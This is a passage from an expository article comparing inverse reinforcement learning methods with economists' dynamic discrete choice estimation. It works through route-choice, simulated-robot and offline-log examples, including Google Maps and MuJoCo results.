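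Ermon and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences*, proved that the economists' models generalise maximum-entropy IRL. The economists' models are more general partly because they allow shocks with other distributions. Ermon and colleagues applied such a model to three years of movements by herders in Ethiopia, using satellite and survey data, so that planners could simulate responses to drought or new rules on access to land. Sharma and colleagues used the same connection in 2017 for the grid-world shortcut. In 2021, Sanghvi and colleagues described the links between the two fields' methods as previously unknown. This gives Ermon and colleagues too little credit, although the 2021 proof also covers the two-step and NPL estimators. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2022), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional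 State Space*, restated the equivalence and then developed an estimator for larger problems.

Different route shares can give the same slope estimate in the linear model. The estimate is −0.83 if half the drivers take the first route to the airport and half take the second, and also if three quarters take the first and a quarter take the third. In the first case, the model predicts that about 12% of drivers take the third route, although nobody does. Comparing predicted and actual route shares would reveal the error, but fixing it would require another feature.

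### When chance affects the trip

The 2008 paper extended its formula to random transitions by assuming that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. The extended formula weights each trajectory by the probability of its chance events multiplied by e raised to its reward. An action's probability is proportional to the total weight of the trajectories that begin with it.

Suppose a driver can take a surface road that always costs 3 units, or a tunnel that costs nothing when clear and 8 units when jammed. The tunnel is equally likely to be clear or jammed, and the driver finds out only after entering. The tunnel costs 4 on average, so the causal model predicts that 27% of drivers take it. The 2008 formula gives the tunnel a weight of 0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e⁻⁸ = 0.50 and the surface road a weight of e⁻³ = 0.05, so it predicts 91%. Jammed trips add almost nothing to the tunnel's weight, so the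 formula treats drivers as if they could count on a clear tunnel.

This error carries over to the estimated reward. If 27% of drivers take the tunnel, a researcher using the 2008 formula will conclude that drivers dislike tunnels by an additional 3.3 units, because the formula predicts that more of them would take it. A researcher using the causal model will infer no additional dislike, because that model averages the value V(s′) over the possible outcomes. The 2008 formula instead averages exp( V(s′) ) and then takes the logarithm, which favours gambles.

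Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories is also a mistake, for a related reason. Gleave and Toyer split this entropy into one part from the transitions and another from the actions, called the causal entropy. The transition part would give the tunnel a bonus of log 2, or 0.69, for its uncertain outcome, and raise its predicted share from 27% to 42%. Osa and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, warn that a policy learned with such a bonus may seek out places where chance plays a large part.

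None of this affects the Pittsburgh results, because the two versions are identical when transitions are deterministic, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances, using five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of hovering. Their controller did better than the demonstrations under the true cost. One trained with maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the imperfect flights optimal.

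### Three explanations for the same randomness

A driver who takes different routes on similar days may be responding to something the researcher cannot see, such as roadworks. This is the economists' explanation. The driver may also like variety, which is what a reward with an entropy bonus literally means, but Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. A third possibility is that the driver may make mistakes, which is how Gleave and Toyer interpret the bonus when the demonstrators are human.

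Machine-learning researchers often do not commit to any of these. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still justifies the principle as the "least biased explanation of the data", which describes the researcher's caution rather than the driver's motives.

Records of states and actions cannot distinguish these explanations, as Kang proved for hidden shocks and an entropy bonus, but the explanations can have opposite implications for welfare. Suppose route A gives the driver 1 unit more reward than route B, the driver takes A on 73% of trips, and a self-driving car would always take A. If the driver takes B because of roadworks on A, the car makes the driver worse off by an average of 0.31 units per trip. A driver who likes variety loses the same amount. But if every trip on B is a mistake, the car makes the driver better off by an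 average of 0.27 units per trip, because it avoids a 1-unit loss on 27% of trips.

Other kinds of data could help tell the explanations apart. If the driver takes B because of roadworks, adding a record of roadworks to the data would make the driver's choices more predictable, but it would not if the driver takes B for variety. If the trips on B are mistakes, clearer directions should reduce them.

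Rawat and Rust mention another explanation, from Matějka and McKay (2015), in which learning about the options has a cost measured by entropy. This model also produces softmax choices, and it implies that free traffic information would change them. However, it covers only a single decision. Extending it to a whole trip would require adding the driver's current beliefs about each road to the state.

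### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. It starts from a prior probability for each possible reward and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P( reward | choices ) ∝ P( choices | reward ) × P( reward )

The result is a distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. This is useful when many rewards fit the same choices, because all of them keep some probability unless the prior excludes them. If two rewards predict exactly the same choices, their relative probability depends only on the prior. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated the full method only in fairly simple environments, such as small, discrete ones.

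For P( choices | reward ), Ramachandran and Amir used the action-based model from the Pittsburgh comparison. It gives each action a in state s a probability proportional to exp( Q*(s,a) ), where Q* is the value of taking that action and choosing perfectly afterwards. If departures from the best action are mistakes, the model describes a driver who may take a wrong turn now but plans as if they will never take another. A researcher could equally use Bayes' rule to combine a prior with the economists' likelihood.

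The two likelihoods can give different predictions even when all routes are equally good. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three such routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, one direction leads to a single route and the other leads to a second junction, where the other two routes split. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model gives the single route 50% and the other two 25% each, because its probabilities at the first junction depend only on the best remaining route in each direction.

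Under the economists' interpretation, the second junction is attractive because the driver will see two new shocks there and can choose the better option, which is worth log 2, or 0.69 units, on average. Ziebart and colleagues considered the 50–25–25 split a defect, since routes with equal rewards should be equally probable. Their argument is less convincing when two of the routes differ only in their last hundred metres, because most drivers would regard them as one route. The even split also depends on the shocks being independent, whereas roadworks on the shared stretch would affect both routes.

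### Scaling up to Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied these methods to a road network with about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips that Google Maps users took over two weeks. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments.

Learning a reward has a practical advantage over learning a policy here. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a policy table would need separate entries for every destination. The reward for each piece of road is the same for all destinations, except at the destination itself, so the program can calculate these rewards once, store them, and find the best route for each request with a fast search.

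Training is much harder, for the same reason as with Rust's nested algorithm. Barnes and colleagues made it feasible in four ways:

- **Regions.** They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. A reward from one region predicted routes in other regions less well.
- **Compression.** They merged segments with only one exit into the next segment and split up junctions with many exits. In a test this made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on accuracy, although merging is only approximate for a nonlinear reward.
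- **Better starting values.** They began the repeated substitution for V from the cost of the cheapest route to the destination. This made maximum-entropy training 16% faster.
- **A limited horizon.** They applied the soft Bellman equation to the next few moves only, and assumed that the driver takes the cheapest route after that.

The last of these includes three of the older methods as special cases. It is maximum-entropy IRL when the horizon is unlimited, the action-based model of Bayesian IRL when the horizon is one move, and maximum margin planning when the horizon is zero. With a horizon of 10 moves, it trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL and was slightly more accurate. Training the final worldwide model still took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over a large cluster.

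A limited horizon also avoids a problem with undiscounted trips. Suppose a driver beside the destination can stop or circle the block in either direction, and each circuit lowers the reward by c. Each additional circuit doubles the number of possible routes and multiplies the relative probability of each route by e⁻ᶜ. The sum over all routes is finite only if 2e⁻ᶜ is less than 1, so c has to exceed 0.69. Even when c is 1, the model predicts that the driver circles again 74% of the time. Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem with maximum-entropy IRL when rewards came close to zero. They proved that the loss becomes infinite when the number of routes grows too fast for the fall in their probability to offset.

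### What the 16 to 24 per cent measures

Barnes and colleagues report a "16-24%" improvement in route quality over a baseline that uses predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They measured quality by how often the best route under the learned reward was exactly the route the user drove, on trips from dates outside the training data.

| | Fastest route | Hand-tuned baseline | Learned reward | Relative gain over baseline |
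|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, worldwide | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 16% |
| Two-wheelers, nine cities | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% | 24% |

The gain for cars is therefore about 7 percentage points, and half of the predicted routes still differ somewhere from the actual ones. The overlap between the two routes, a more lenient measure, rises from 69.1% to 72.1% for cars. The abstract describes the whole range as global, but the 24% figure comes from mopeds and scooters in nine cities. None of these figures measures travel time or whether users were happier with their routes.

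All the trips came from people using turn-by-turn navigation. Many were presumably following a route Google Maps had suggested, so their choices reflect its recommendations as well as their own preferences.

Most of the improvement came from a more detailed reward rather than the choice of IRL method. In the nine cities, a linear reward raised the share of exact matches for cars from 42.7% to 45.5%. Adding a neural network and a separate parameter for every connection between road segments, which account for nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters, raised it to 50.3%. With the same detailed reward, maximum-entropy IRL reached 50.1% for cars and 54.9% for two-wheelers, and the Bayesian version reached 49.9% and 55.5%. Barnes and colleagues suggest that their limited horizon fits best because people compare all routes over a short distance and approximate beyond it, but the differences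 in accuracy between methods are too small to show how people choose.

Some of the separate parameters compensate for errors in the map and reveal little about what users value. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it has a gate, so the baseline sent drivers on a long detour, even though the gate is never closed. The learned reward includes a large bonus for the gated segment, which cancels the mistaken penalty and corrects the prediction.

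The separate parameters are also not unique, because adding a shaping term changes no route choice for any destination. A penalty on large parameters helps pick one version. All the versions predict the same new routes if a road closes. But if a city builds a road, its reward has to come from general features such as length and speed limit, and predictions of how many drivers will use it can depend on which version training happened to select.

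## Simulated robots

A robot's joints can take any angle and turn at any speed, so a program can't list every state as it can for the finite number of segments in Google's worldwide road network. Researchers usually test estimators for such problems on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They choose a reward, such as one for running forward, train a computer-controlled expert to earn it, and hide the reward from the method they are testing. As with the grid worlds, they know the true reward in advance.

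### The curse of dimensionality

The standard simulated hopper, a single leg that moves by hopping, needs 11 numbers to describe its state. Dividing the range of each number into 10 intervals, much as Rust divided mileage into bins, gives a grid of 10¹¹ states, or 100 billion. Even this grid is coarse, since a joint with a range of 150 degrees gets intervals 15 degrees wide. The number of operations in a Newton step grows with the cube of the number of states, so one step would take about 10³³ operations. A computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need some 30 million years to finish it, and each additional state variable would multiply that time by 1,000.

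Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 result by Chow and Tsitsiklis that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. With d continuous state variables and c continuous action variables, the work needed to compute V to within an error ε grows at least as fast as 1/[(1−β)ε] raised to the power 2d + c. For the hopper, which has three action variables, the power is 25, so halving the permitted error multiplies this lower bound by about 34 million.

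The bound concerns the hardest problems with that many variables, and the problem for a particular robot may be much easier. Researchers therefore represent V or Q by a neural network and adjust its weights until the Bellman equation nearly holds at a sample of states. V can have a large error even when the error in the equation is small. If the network's values are all too high by 100 and β is 0.99, the two sides of the equation differ by only 1. This error is harmless because adding a constant to every value does not change the choice of action, but errors that vary slowly from state to state can also be hard to detect.

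Training such a network can take millions of simulated steps for a single reward, so solving the decision problem again for every trial reward, as Rust does, becomes impractical.

### Updating the reward and the policy together

Finn, Levine and Abbeel's *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) brought maximum-entropy IRL to continuous control by solving the inner problem only partially. According to Rawat and Rust, it improves the policy for only a few rounds before each change to its neural-network reward. The partially improved policy produces trajectories in the wrong proportions, so the method reweights them. A trajectory that is twice as probable under the current reward as under the policy that produced it counts double.

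Zeng, Hong and Garcia gave a shortcut of this kind a convergence guarantee in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*. They pose imitation as a maximum likelihood problem with two levels:

- **Upper level:** choose θ to maximise the expected discounted sum of log π(aₜ|sₜ; θ) over the expert's trajectories.
- **Lower level:** π(a|s; θ) must be the optimal softmax policy for the reward r(s,a;θ).

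Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the same cancellation of V terms as in the taxi model simplifies the upper level to

L(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ βᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ;θ) ] − E[ V(s₀;θ) ]

The first term is what the expert earns under the trial reward, and the second is the soft value of behaving optimally from the same starting states. Raising the reward by the same amount everywhere raises both terms equally, so the likelihood improves only if a change raises the reward for what the expert did relative to the alternatives.

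With random transitions, the V terms cancel only on average. A handful of trajectories in a space with many dimensions may be a poor sample of the possible next states, which leaves an error in the ordinary likelihood. Zeng and colleagues avoid this error by maximising the simplified formula directly. They take the expert's reward from the recorded trajectories, and everything that concerns V from the simulator. Each round then goes as follows:

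1. Estimate Q for the current policy under the current reward.
2. Improve the policy once, by making π(a|s) proportional to exp( Q(s,a) ).
3. Draw one trajectory from the expert's records and simulate one with the new policy.
4. For each weight in θ, add up the discounted slopes of the reward along each trajectory, and subtract the policy's total from the expert's.
5. Move θ a small step α in the direction of this difference.

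Step 4 extends the rule "expert's feature total minus model's" to nonlinear rewards. As a simple case, suppose the reward is θ times forward speed, and the discounted total of speed is 300 for the expert and 120 for the current policy. The difference is 180, so a step size of 0.001 raises θ by 0.18. The larger θ gives speed more weight in the policy, and θ keeps rising until the two totals match on average.

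### Why the inner problem can stay unsolved

A full solution for one trial reward would be out of date as soon as the reward changed, but the previous policy is still nearly right after a small change.

The proof tracks the largest difference between the current policy's Q and the optimal Q for the current reward. One policy improvement multiplies this gap by at most β. The next reward step can widen it by at most an amount proportional to α, because the reward changes smoothly with θ and its slopes are bounded. If β is 0.9 and each reward step adds at most 0.01, a gap of 5 shrinks to about 0.13 within 50 rounds and settles at no more than 0.1. A step size one tenth as large would lower that limit to 0.01. The policy therefore follows the changing optimum closely enough for the difference in step 4 to point in roughly the right direction.

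With very small steps, the reward takes many rounds to change much. To balance this against the benefit of small steps, Zeng and colleagues make α proportional to 1/√K for a run of K rounds. They prove bounds on the average error in the log of the policy and on the average squared slope of the likelihood. Apart from a term for the error in estimating Q, both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so cutting them to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds.

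### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that the reward is bounded and that its slopes with respect to θ are bounded and change smoothly. It also assumes that under any policy the robot's state gradually becomes independent of where it started, at a geometric rate. Finally, the researcher must know the transition law or have a simulator. (Estimation from records alone needs other methods.)

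These conditions do not fully cover the robots. The theory assumes a finite set of actions, while a robot can apply any force within a range. The constants in the bound also grow with the square root of the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite for a continuous robot. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and leave the extension to neural-network policies for later work. The evidence that the algorithm works on the robots therefore comes from its scores.

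The theorem also guarantees only that the slope of the likelihood approaches zero. With a neural-network reward, this can happen at a local maximum far from the best fit. If the reward is linear in known features, the simplified likelihood is concave, so it has no local maxima below the highest one. If the researcher also knows the rewards of an anchor action, the maximum is unique and the algorithm's estimates converge to it. Without the anchor, the estimated policy still approaches the expert's, but the reward parameters are no longer guaranteed to converge. Even with linear rewards, the likelihood Rust used, which counts every month equally, is not concave for the four Chance buses in his data.

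For the linear case, there is also a bound on how many demonstrations are enough. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.99, and the researcher wants the discounted log-likelihood to be within 1 unit of its value at the true parameters, with 95% confidence. The formula then gives about 74,000 trajectories. The number needed could be even higher, because the inequality behind the formula applies to a θ fixed in advance, whereas the search chooses θ to fit the recorded trajectories. The experiments used five trajectories or fewer, so their success must come from features of the tasks that the bound doesn't take into account.

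### Imitation without a lasting reward

A researcher who only wants the robot to move like the expert does not need to estimate the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) describe a policy by the discounted number of times it visits each state-action pair. No two policies have the same counts, so a policy that matches the expert's counts is the expert's policy. Ho and Ermon prove that maximum causal entropy IRL with an unrestricted reward, followed by training on that reward, produces a policy with exactly the expert's counts. The reward is only a set of Lagrange multipliers that enforce this match.

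Exact matching makes little sense with limited data. The records never show most of the states a robot could be in, and an exact match would require the policy to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, instead borrows the idea of generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces imitations and another tries to detect them:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its states and actions.
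2. Train a classifier D(s,a) to estimate the probability that a pair came from the expert and not from the policy.
3. Use the classifier's output as a temporary reward, and adjust the policy towards pairs that look like the expert's.

If the expert visits a state-action pair three times as often as the policy does, an ideal classifier gives a probability of 0.75 that the pair came from the expert, and the policy learns to visit it more often. Once the policy visits every pair as often as the expert does, the classifier outputs 0.5 for all of them. The temporary reward is then the same for every state and action, so it contains no information about what the expert wanted.

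GAIL did much better than earlier methods in Ho and Ermon's tests. On most of the MuJoCo robots it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. A cloned policy makes small errors that take the robot into positions the expert was never in, where it makes larger errors. GAIL can learn to recover from such positions in simulation, but it needs about as much simulation as training the expert from the true reward did. On Reacher, a simulated arm, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

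### Scores from five demonstrations

Zeng and colleagues compared their algorithm with cloning, GAIL and two recent methods for learning rewards. One, IQ-Learn, estimates Q directly and then derives a reward from it. The other, from *f-IRL* (2020), fits a reward that depends only on the state, by matching how often the expert visits each state. Every method learned from five expert trajectories per robot, and the scores are totals of the true reward, averaged over five training runs.

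| Robot | Cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | Single-loop, state-only reward | Single-loop, state-action reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 103 | 2,763 | 3,039 | 3,116 | 3,131 | 3,290 | 3,531 |
| Half-cheetah | 156 | 3,085 | 4,563 | 4,752 | 4,661 | 4,846 | 5,073 |
| Walker | 283 | 3,610 | 4,361 | 4,562 | 4,368 | 4,703 | 5,472 |
| Ant | 962 | 2,972 | 4,363 | 5,124 | 4,832 | 5,157 | 5,857 |
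| Humanoid | 548 | 3,175 | 5,227 | 5,400 | 5,149 | 5,282 | 5,339 |

The single-loop algorithm with a state-action reward reaches 86% to 99% of the expert's score and scores highest on every robot except the humanoid. Its lead over f-IRL is small, at 0.6% for the ant and 5.6% for the hopper, and the table doesn't show how much scores varied across the five runs. The IQ-Learn scores for the ant and humanoid come from that method's original paper because Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce them. GAIL's 59% on the humanoid is also far below the full expert score that Ho and Ermon reported. The two teams used different training algorithms and demonstrations, which evidently affect the results a lot.

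A high score in this table means that the estimated reward, or the policy trained with it, leads this robot to do what the expert would do. It is weak evidence that the reward is right, because any shaped version of the true reward would score just as well. GAIL scores well above cloning without producing a usable reward.

The problem is also easier than it was with Harold Zurcher, because the experts are programs trained to maximise a reward that the researchers wrote. The assumption that the expert optimises therefore holds almost by construction.

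### Separating the reward from the shaping term

A better test is to change the robot and train it again with the estimated reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method called AIRL to pass such tests. Like GAIL, it trains a classifier against a policy, but the classifier has a fixed form:

D = exp( f ) / [ exp( f ) + π(a|s) ]

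When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5, so f must equal log π(a|s). If f can be any function of the state and action, AIRL therefore recovers only the trivial estimator from the two-state example. Fu and colleagues' solution is to split f into a reward g and a shaping term with potential h:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + β h(s′) − h(s)

Suppose the true reward r depends only on the state and each action leads to a single next state with certainty. The value identity then gives log π(a|s) = r(s) + β V(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as f. If the expert can go from one state to either A or B, the log probabilities of the two choices differ by β times the difference in value between A and B. When a chain of such comparisons links all the states, the data determine h up to a constant. Subtracting the shaping term from f then leaves the true reward, also up to a constant.

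The proof requires both conditions. When transitions are random, f depends on which state happens to come next, and the separation is only approximate. The restriction to state-only rewards is also an assumption about the expert. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the true reward must also depend only on the state.

The engine manager's choices rule out a state-only reward. A reward that also depends on the action needs an anchor, as in a later application of AIRL to readers of serial fiction.

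Fu and colleagues first tested the method on small random problems with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward, but the state-action version recovered a shaped one. When the transition law changed, a policy trained on the shaped reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

A reward that depends only on the state lowers scores when the robot stays the same. In Fu and colleagues' imitation tests with 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,840 on the half-cheetah with a state-action reward but 892 with a state-only one. The state-only version of the single-loop algorithm also scored 2.5% to 7% lower than the state-action version on all five robots. A likely reason is that the standard rewards for these robots penalize effort, which depends on the action.

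### The ant with disabled legs

For a harder test, Fu and colleagues used a four-legged "ant". The healthy ant runs sideways relative to its body. They learned a reward from its runs, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which repeats the experiment, points out that the altered ant cannot move sideways, so copying the old gait is useless. When retrained with AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled with its hind legs.

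Zeng and colleagues later ran the same test with a single expert trajectory. The scores measure how well the disabled ant moves forward under the true reward:

| Source of the disabled ant's behaviour | Fu and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy from the healthy ant | −58.8 | – |
| Guided cost learning with a classifier, state-only reward | −43.4 | – |
| IQ-Learn reward | – | −1.0 |
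| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 | 130.3 |
| f-IRL reward | – | 156.5 |
| Single-loop, state-only reward | – | 187.7 |
| True reward | 315.5 | 320.2 |

GAIL performed nearly as well as the expert on the healthy ant but failed on the disabled one, so a good imitation score is poor evidence of transfer. AIRL's reward clearly contains something that GAIL's policy does not. Still, AIRL scores only 41% of what the true reward achieves, which is hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' general description of their results as "optimal or near-optimal". The single-loop algorithm reaches 59%. The disabled ant does much better when trained with the true reward, so the estimated rewards must be either wrong in some respect or harder to learn from.

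The comparison between AIRL and the newer methods is weak. AIRL's score is identical in both columns, so Zeng and colleagues apparently took it from the 2017 paper. The f-IRL team also used the published score, after their own runs failed to match it. Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out of their imitation table because it performed badly even after much tuning. The published transfer result may depend on settings that other teams did not find.

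AIRL's success also depends on how the body changes. In *oIRL* (2020), AIRL's reward scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on an ant whose legs were all twice as long. The longer-legged ant has the same joints and task, so a reward that still works after one change to the body may fail after another.

Zeng and colleagues also tried learning a reward directly on the disabled ant from the healthy ant's demonstration. Their algorithm scored 221.5 this way, better than when they transferred a finished reward, while AIRL scored −5.4. This approach is useful for training a robot whose body differs from the expert's. The learned reward is harder to interpret as an estimate of the expert's reward, because the likelihood is computed as if the healthy ant had been choosing actions for the disabled body.

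Fu and colleagues' other transfer test changed the surroundings instead of the body. A moving point learned to reach a goal by going left around a wall, and then had to go right around it. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards still favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

### Adversarial estimation in economics

Economists can use the same contest between a simulator and a classifier to estimate a model's parameters. In *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*, Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2020) replace GAIL's flexible policy with a structural model whose parameters θ describe preferences. For each trial θ, they simulate data from the model and train a classifier to tell them from the real data. They choose the θ that makes this hardest, by solving

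min over θ, max over D: average of log D(real) + average of log( 1 − D(simulated) )

A classifier that can only guess gives every observation a probability of 0.5, which makes the objective −1.39. A perfect classifier raises it to 0.

This approach is useful when a researcher can simulate a model but cannot calculate its likelihood. Economists usually estimate such models with the simulated method of moments, choosing parameters so that certain averages, such as mean savings at each age, match in the real and simulated data. The researcher must choose which averages to match, and using too many makes the estimates unreliable in moderate samples.

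Kaji and colleagues show how the adversarial estimate depends on the classifier. With a simple logistic classifier, it is equivalent in large samples to matching averages with the best possible weights. It is equivalent to maximum likelihood if the classifier is ideal, meaning that it uses the exact ratio of each observation's probability under the true process to its probability under the model. A neural network can approximate the ideal classifier from data. If the model is correct and the network is rich enough, the estimate is as precise as maximum likelihood, apart from simulation noise. Simulation noise doubles the variance when there are as many simulated observations as real ones, and adds 10% when there are ten times as many.

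Rawat and Rust take this result as a justification for adversarial IRL, since the classifier in effect selects the most informative comparisons. But the precision result applies when the model is correct and the data determine its parameters. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour also produce the same simulated data, so no classifier can distinguish them. If the model is wrong, the estimate converges to the parameters whose simulated data are hardest to distinguish from the real data, and these need not describe anyone's preferences.

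Kaji and colleagues applied the method to retired Americans, who may hold on to their savings because they could live a long time, face large medical bills, or want to leave money to their heirs. They estimate that the wish to leave a bequest is an important reason for saving at every level of wealth. They suggest that unexpected changes in health help reveal this motive. Someone who falls ill has fewer years to provide for, so continued saving may point to a bequest motive, but it may also be for medical bills. The structural model must be used to separate these two explanations, because the classifier can only test whether the histories the model generates look real.

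## Logged data without a model of the environment

The algorithms that trained robots needed only a few recorded trajectories from the expert, but they could run a simulator any number of times. A researcher who studies when sick employees see a doctor has only a log, in which each entry gives a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The researcher cannot rerun an illness to see how else it might have gone.

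The researcher could try to estimate the transition law from the log. Rust did this for buses by counting how often a bus's mileage moved up zero, one or two bins. But if the state consists of 50 measurements, the researcher has to estimate the joint distribution of next period's 50 measurements for every combination of today's measurements and action. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, point out that this task gets exponentially harder as the number of state variables grows, and that errors in the estimated law can compound in later stages of the estimation.

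Model-free estimators skip estimating the transition law. The soft Bellman equation uses that law only to compute one number for each state and action, the expected value E( V(s′) | s,a ). The value of a single recorded next state is a noisy but unbiased estimate of that number.

### Why squaring the one-step error misleads

For each entry in the log, the one-step error, or temporal-difference error, is

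r(s,a) + β V(s′) − Q(s,a)

The researcher can compute this error for any trial Q wherever the reward is known, as it is for an anchor action. If Q is right, the errors average zero in every state. However, minimising the average squared error gives the wrong Q.

Suppose the only action in a first state has a known reward of 0 and leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. Each of those states has one action, which ends the problem and gives a reward of 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. With β = 0.9, the first state is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Even with these correct values, the one-step error in the first state is 4.5 when the good state follows and −4.5 when the bad one does. The errors average zero, but their squares average 20.25.

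The researcher can lower this total by assigning incorrect values to the states. Valuing the good state at 7.76 and the bad one at 2.24 shrinks the errors in the first state to about ±2.49, and their squares average 6.18. The misstated end values add 5.01, for a total of 11.19. This is the lowest possible total, so a researcher who minimises squared errors will choose these incorrect values, however long the log is.

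The general formula, which both Rawat and Rust and Kang derive, is

average squared error = (average error)² + β² × variance of V(s′)

for each state and action. The researcher wants to minimise the first term on the right. Minimising the whole expression also pushes down the second, and so favours values that differ too little between possible next states.

A simulator can draw two independent next states from the same state and action, and the product of the two errors averages to the square of the mean error. A log with many continuous state variables practically never contains the same state twice, so it can't provide the second draw. If states do recur often, the researcher can estimate the transition law by counting. When transitions are deterministic, as in the taxi model, squaring the error from a single draw adds no bias because the variance is zero.

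### Temporal differences in the two-step estimator

Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) avoid squaring this error in a version of Hotz and Miller's two-step estimator. Each discounted feature total in that estimator equals the feature's current amount plus β times the expected total from the next state and action onward. Two consecutive log entries are therefore enough to compute a one-step error for the total, without the transition law.

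They offer two ways to use these errors. The semi-gradient method writes the total as a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state and action, and picks the weights so that the one-step errors average zero after multiplication by each function. The method does not square the errors, so the variance does not enter these conditions. In the example above, with a separate function for each state, the conditions give exactly 10, 0 and 4.5.

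Approximate value iteration instead holds the current estimates fixed, uses them to compute a target for each entry, and fits new estimates to the targets by regression. If the estimates start at zero, the first round in the example gives the end states their correct values of 10 and 0, and the second gives the first state 4.5. The regression cannot reduce the variance of the next state's value, because that value stays fixed during each round. Any machine-learning prediction method can do the fitting.

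The semi-gradient method can only find totals that the chosen functions can represent. In approximate value iteration, errors from one regression carry into the targets of the next, and Kang and colleagues class the method as unstable when the approximation is nonlinear. The risk of instability may be smaller here than in reinforcement learning generally. Rawat and Rust explain that the classic failures combine function approximation, targets that move with the estimates, and data from a different policy than the one being evaluated. The two-step estimator avoids the third condition because it evaluates the expert's policy on the expert's own data.

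Errors in the totals still carry over to the reward weights, which come from a logit as before. Adusumilli and Eckardt therefore add a correction for first-stage error. Such corrections use the log to estimate the first stage's average error. Suppose a regression smooths too much and values the first state at 4.0 instead of 4.5. The one-step errors in that state average 0.5, and adding this to 4.0 gives the right value. In longer problems, the correction also includes the errors in later states, weighted by how often the expert reaches them, after discounting.

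Their estimator lets the researcher treat the choice probabilities and the recursive terms flexibly, but the reward must still have a known form with a limited number of parameters.

### A second network to remove the variance

Kang and colleagues drop that restriction. Their method, GLADIUS, trains one neural network to represent Q and a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s′) from the current state and action. It combines three quantities:

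1. the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices, using the softmax rule;
2. the squared one-step error, for entries where the expert took the anchor action;
3. minus β² times the squared error of the second network's predictions, for the same entries.

The likelihood determines only differences in Q between actions in the same state, so the method needs the anchor's known reward to set the level of Q. When the second network correctly predicts the average of V(s′), its mean squared error equals the variance of V(s′). Subtracting this variance leaves only the error the researcher wants to minimise.

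In the example, the second network predicts 5 for the first state. With the correct values, the third quantity is 0.81 × 25 = 20.25, which cancels the squared error. With the compressed values of 7.76 and 2.24, it is 6.18, which reduces the squared error from 11.19 to 5.01. The correct values now have the lowest total.

Training alternates between the two networks, first improving the predictions of V(s′) with Q fixed, then improving Q with the predictions fixed. After training, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β ζ(s,a) gives the reward for every action, not only the anchor.

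Alternating schemes of this kind can stall far from the best solution. Kang and colleagues prove that theirs does not by showing that the objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This condition requires the squared slope to be at least a fixed multiple of the objective's height above its minimum value, so the slope can be zero only where the objective is at its minimum. The resulting bound on the expected squared error in the network's parameters has two parts. One falls with the number of training steps T, at best in proportion to 1/√T. The other falls in proportion to 1/N for N log entries, so four times as many entries halve the typical statistical error.

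This is stronger than the guarantee for the single-loop robot algorithm, which with a neural-network reward ensures only that the slope approaches zero. But it requires strong conditions. The network must be able to represent the true Q exactly, and its slopes must be well behaved throughout a region containing both the starting point and the solution. Kang and colleagues cite results that sufficiently deep and wide smooth networks meet the second condition with high probability. Their bus experiments use two hidden layers of ten units each, so it is unclear whether the theorem covers them.

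### Buses with known costs

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on data from simulated buses, for which they had set the true reward. Mileage runs from 1 to 20. Keeping the engine costs 1 per unit of mileage, and replacing it costs 5. Mileage rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 each period with equal probability, and β is 0.95. They recorded each bus for 100 periods, used 80% of the buses for estimation, and measured the average percentage error of the estimated reward on the rest.

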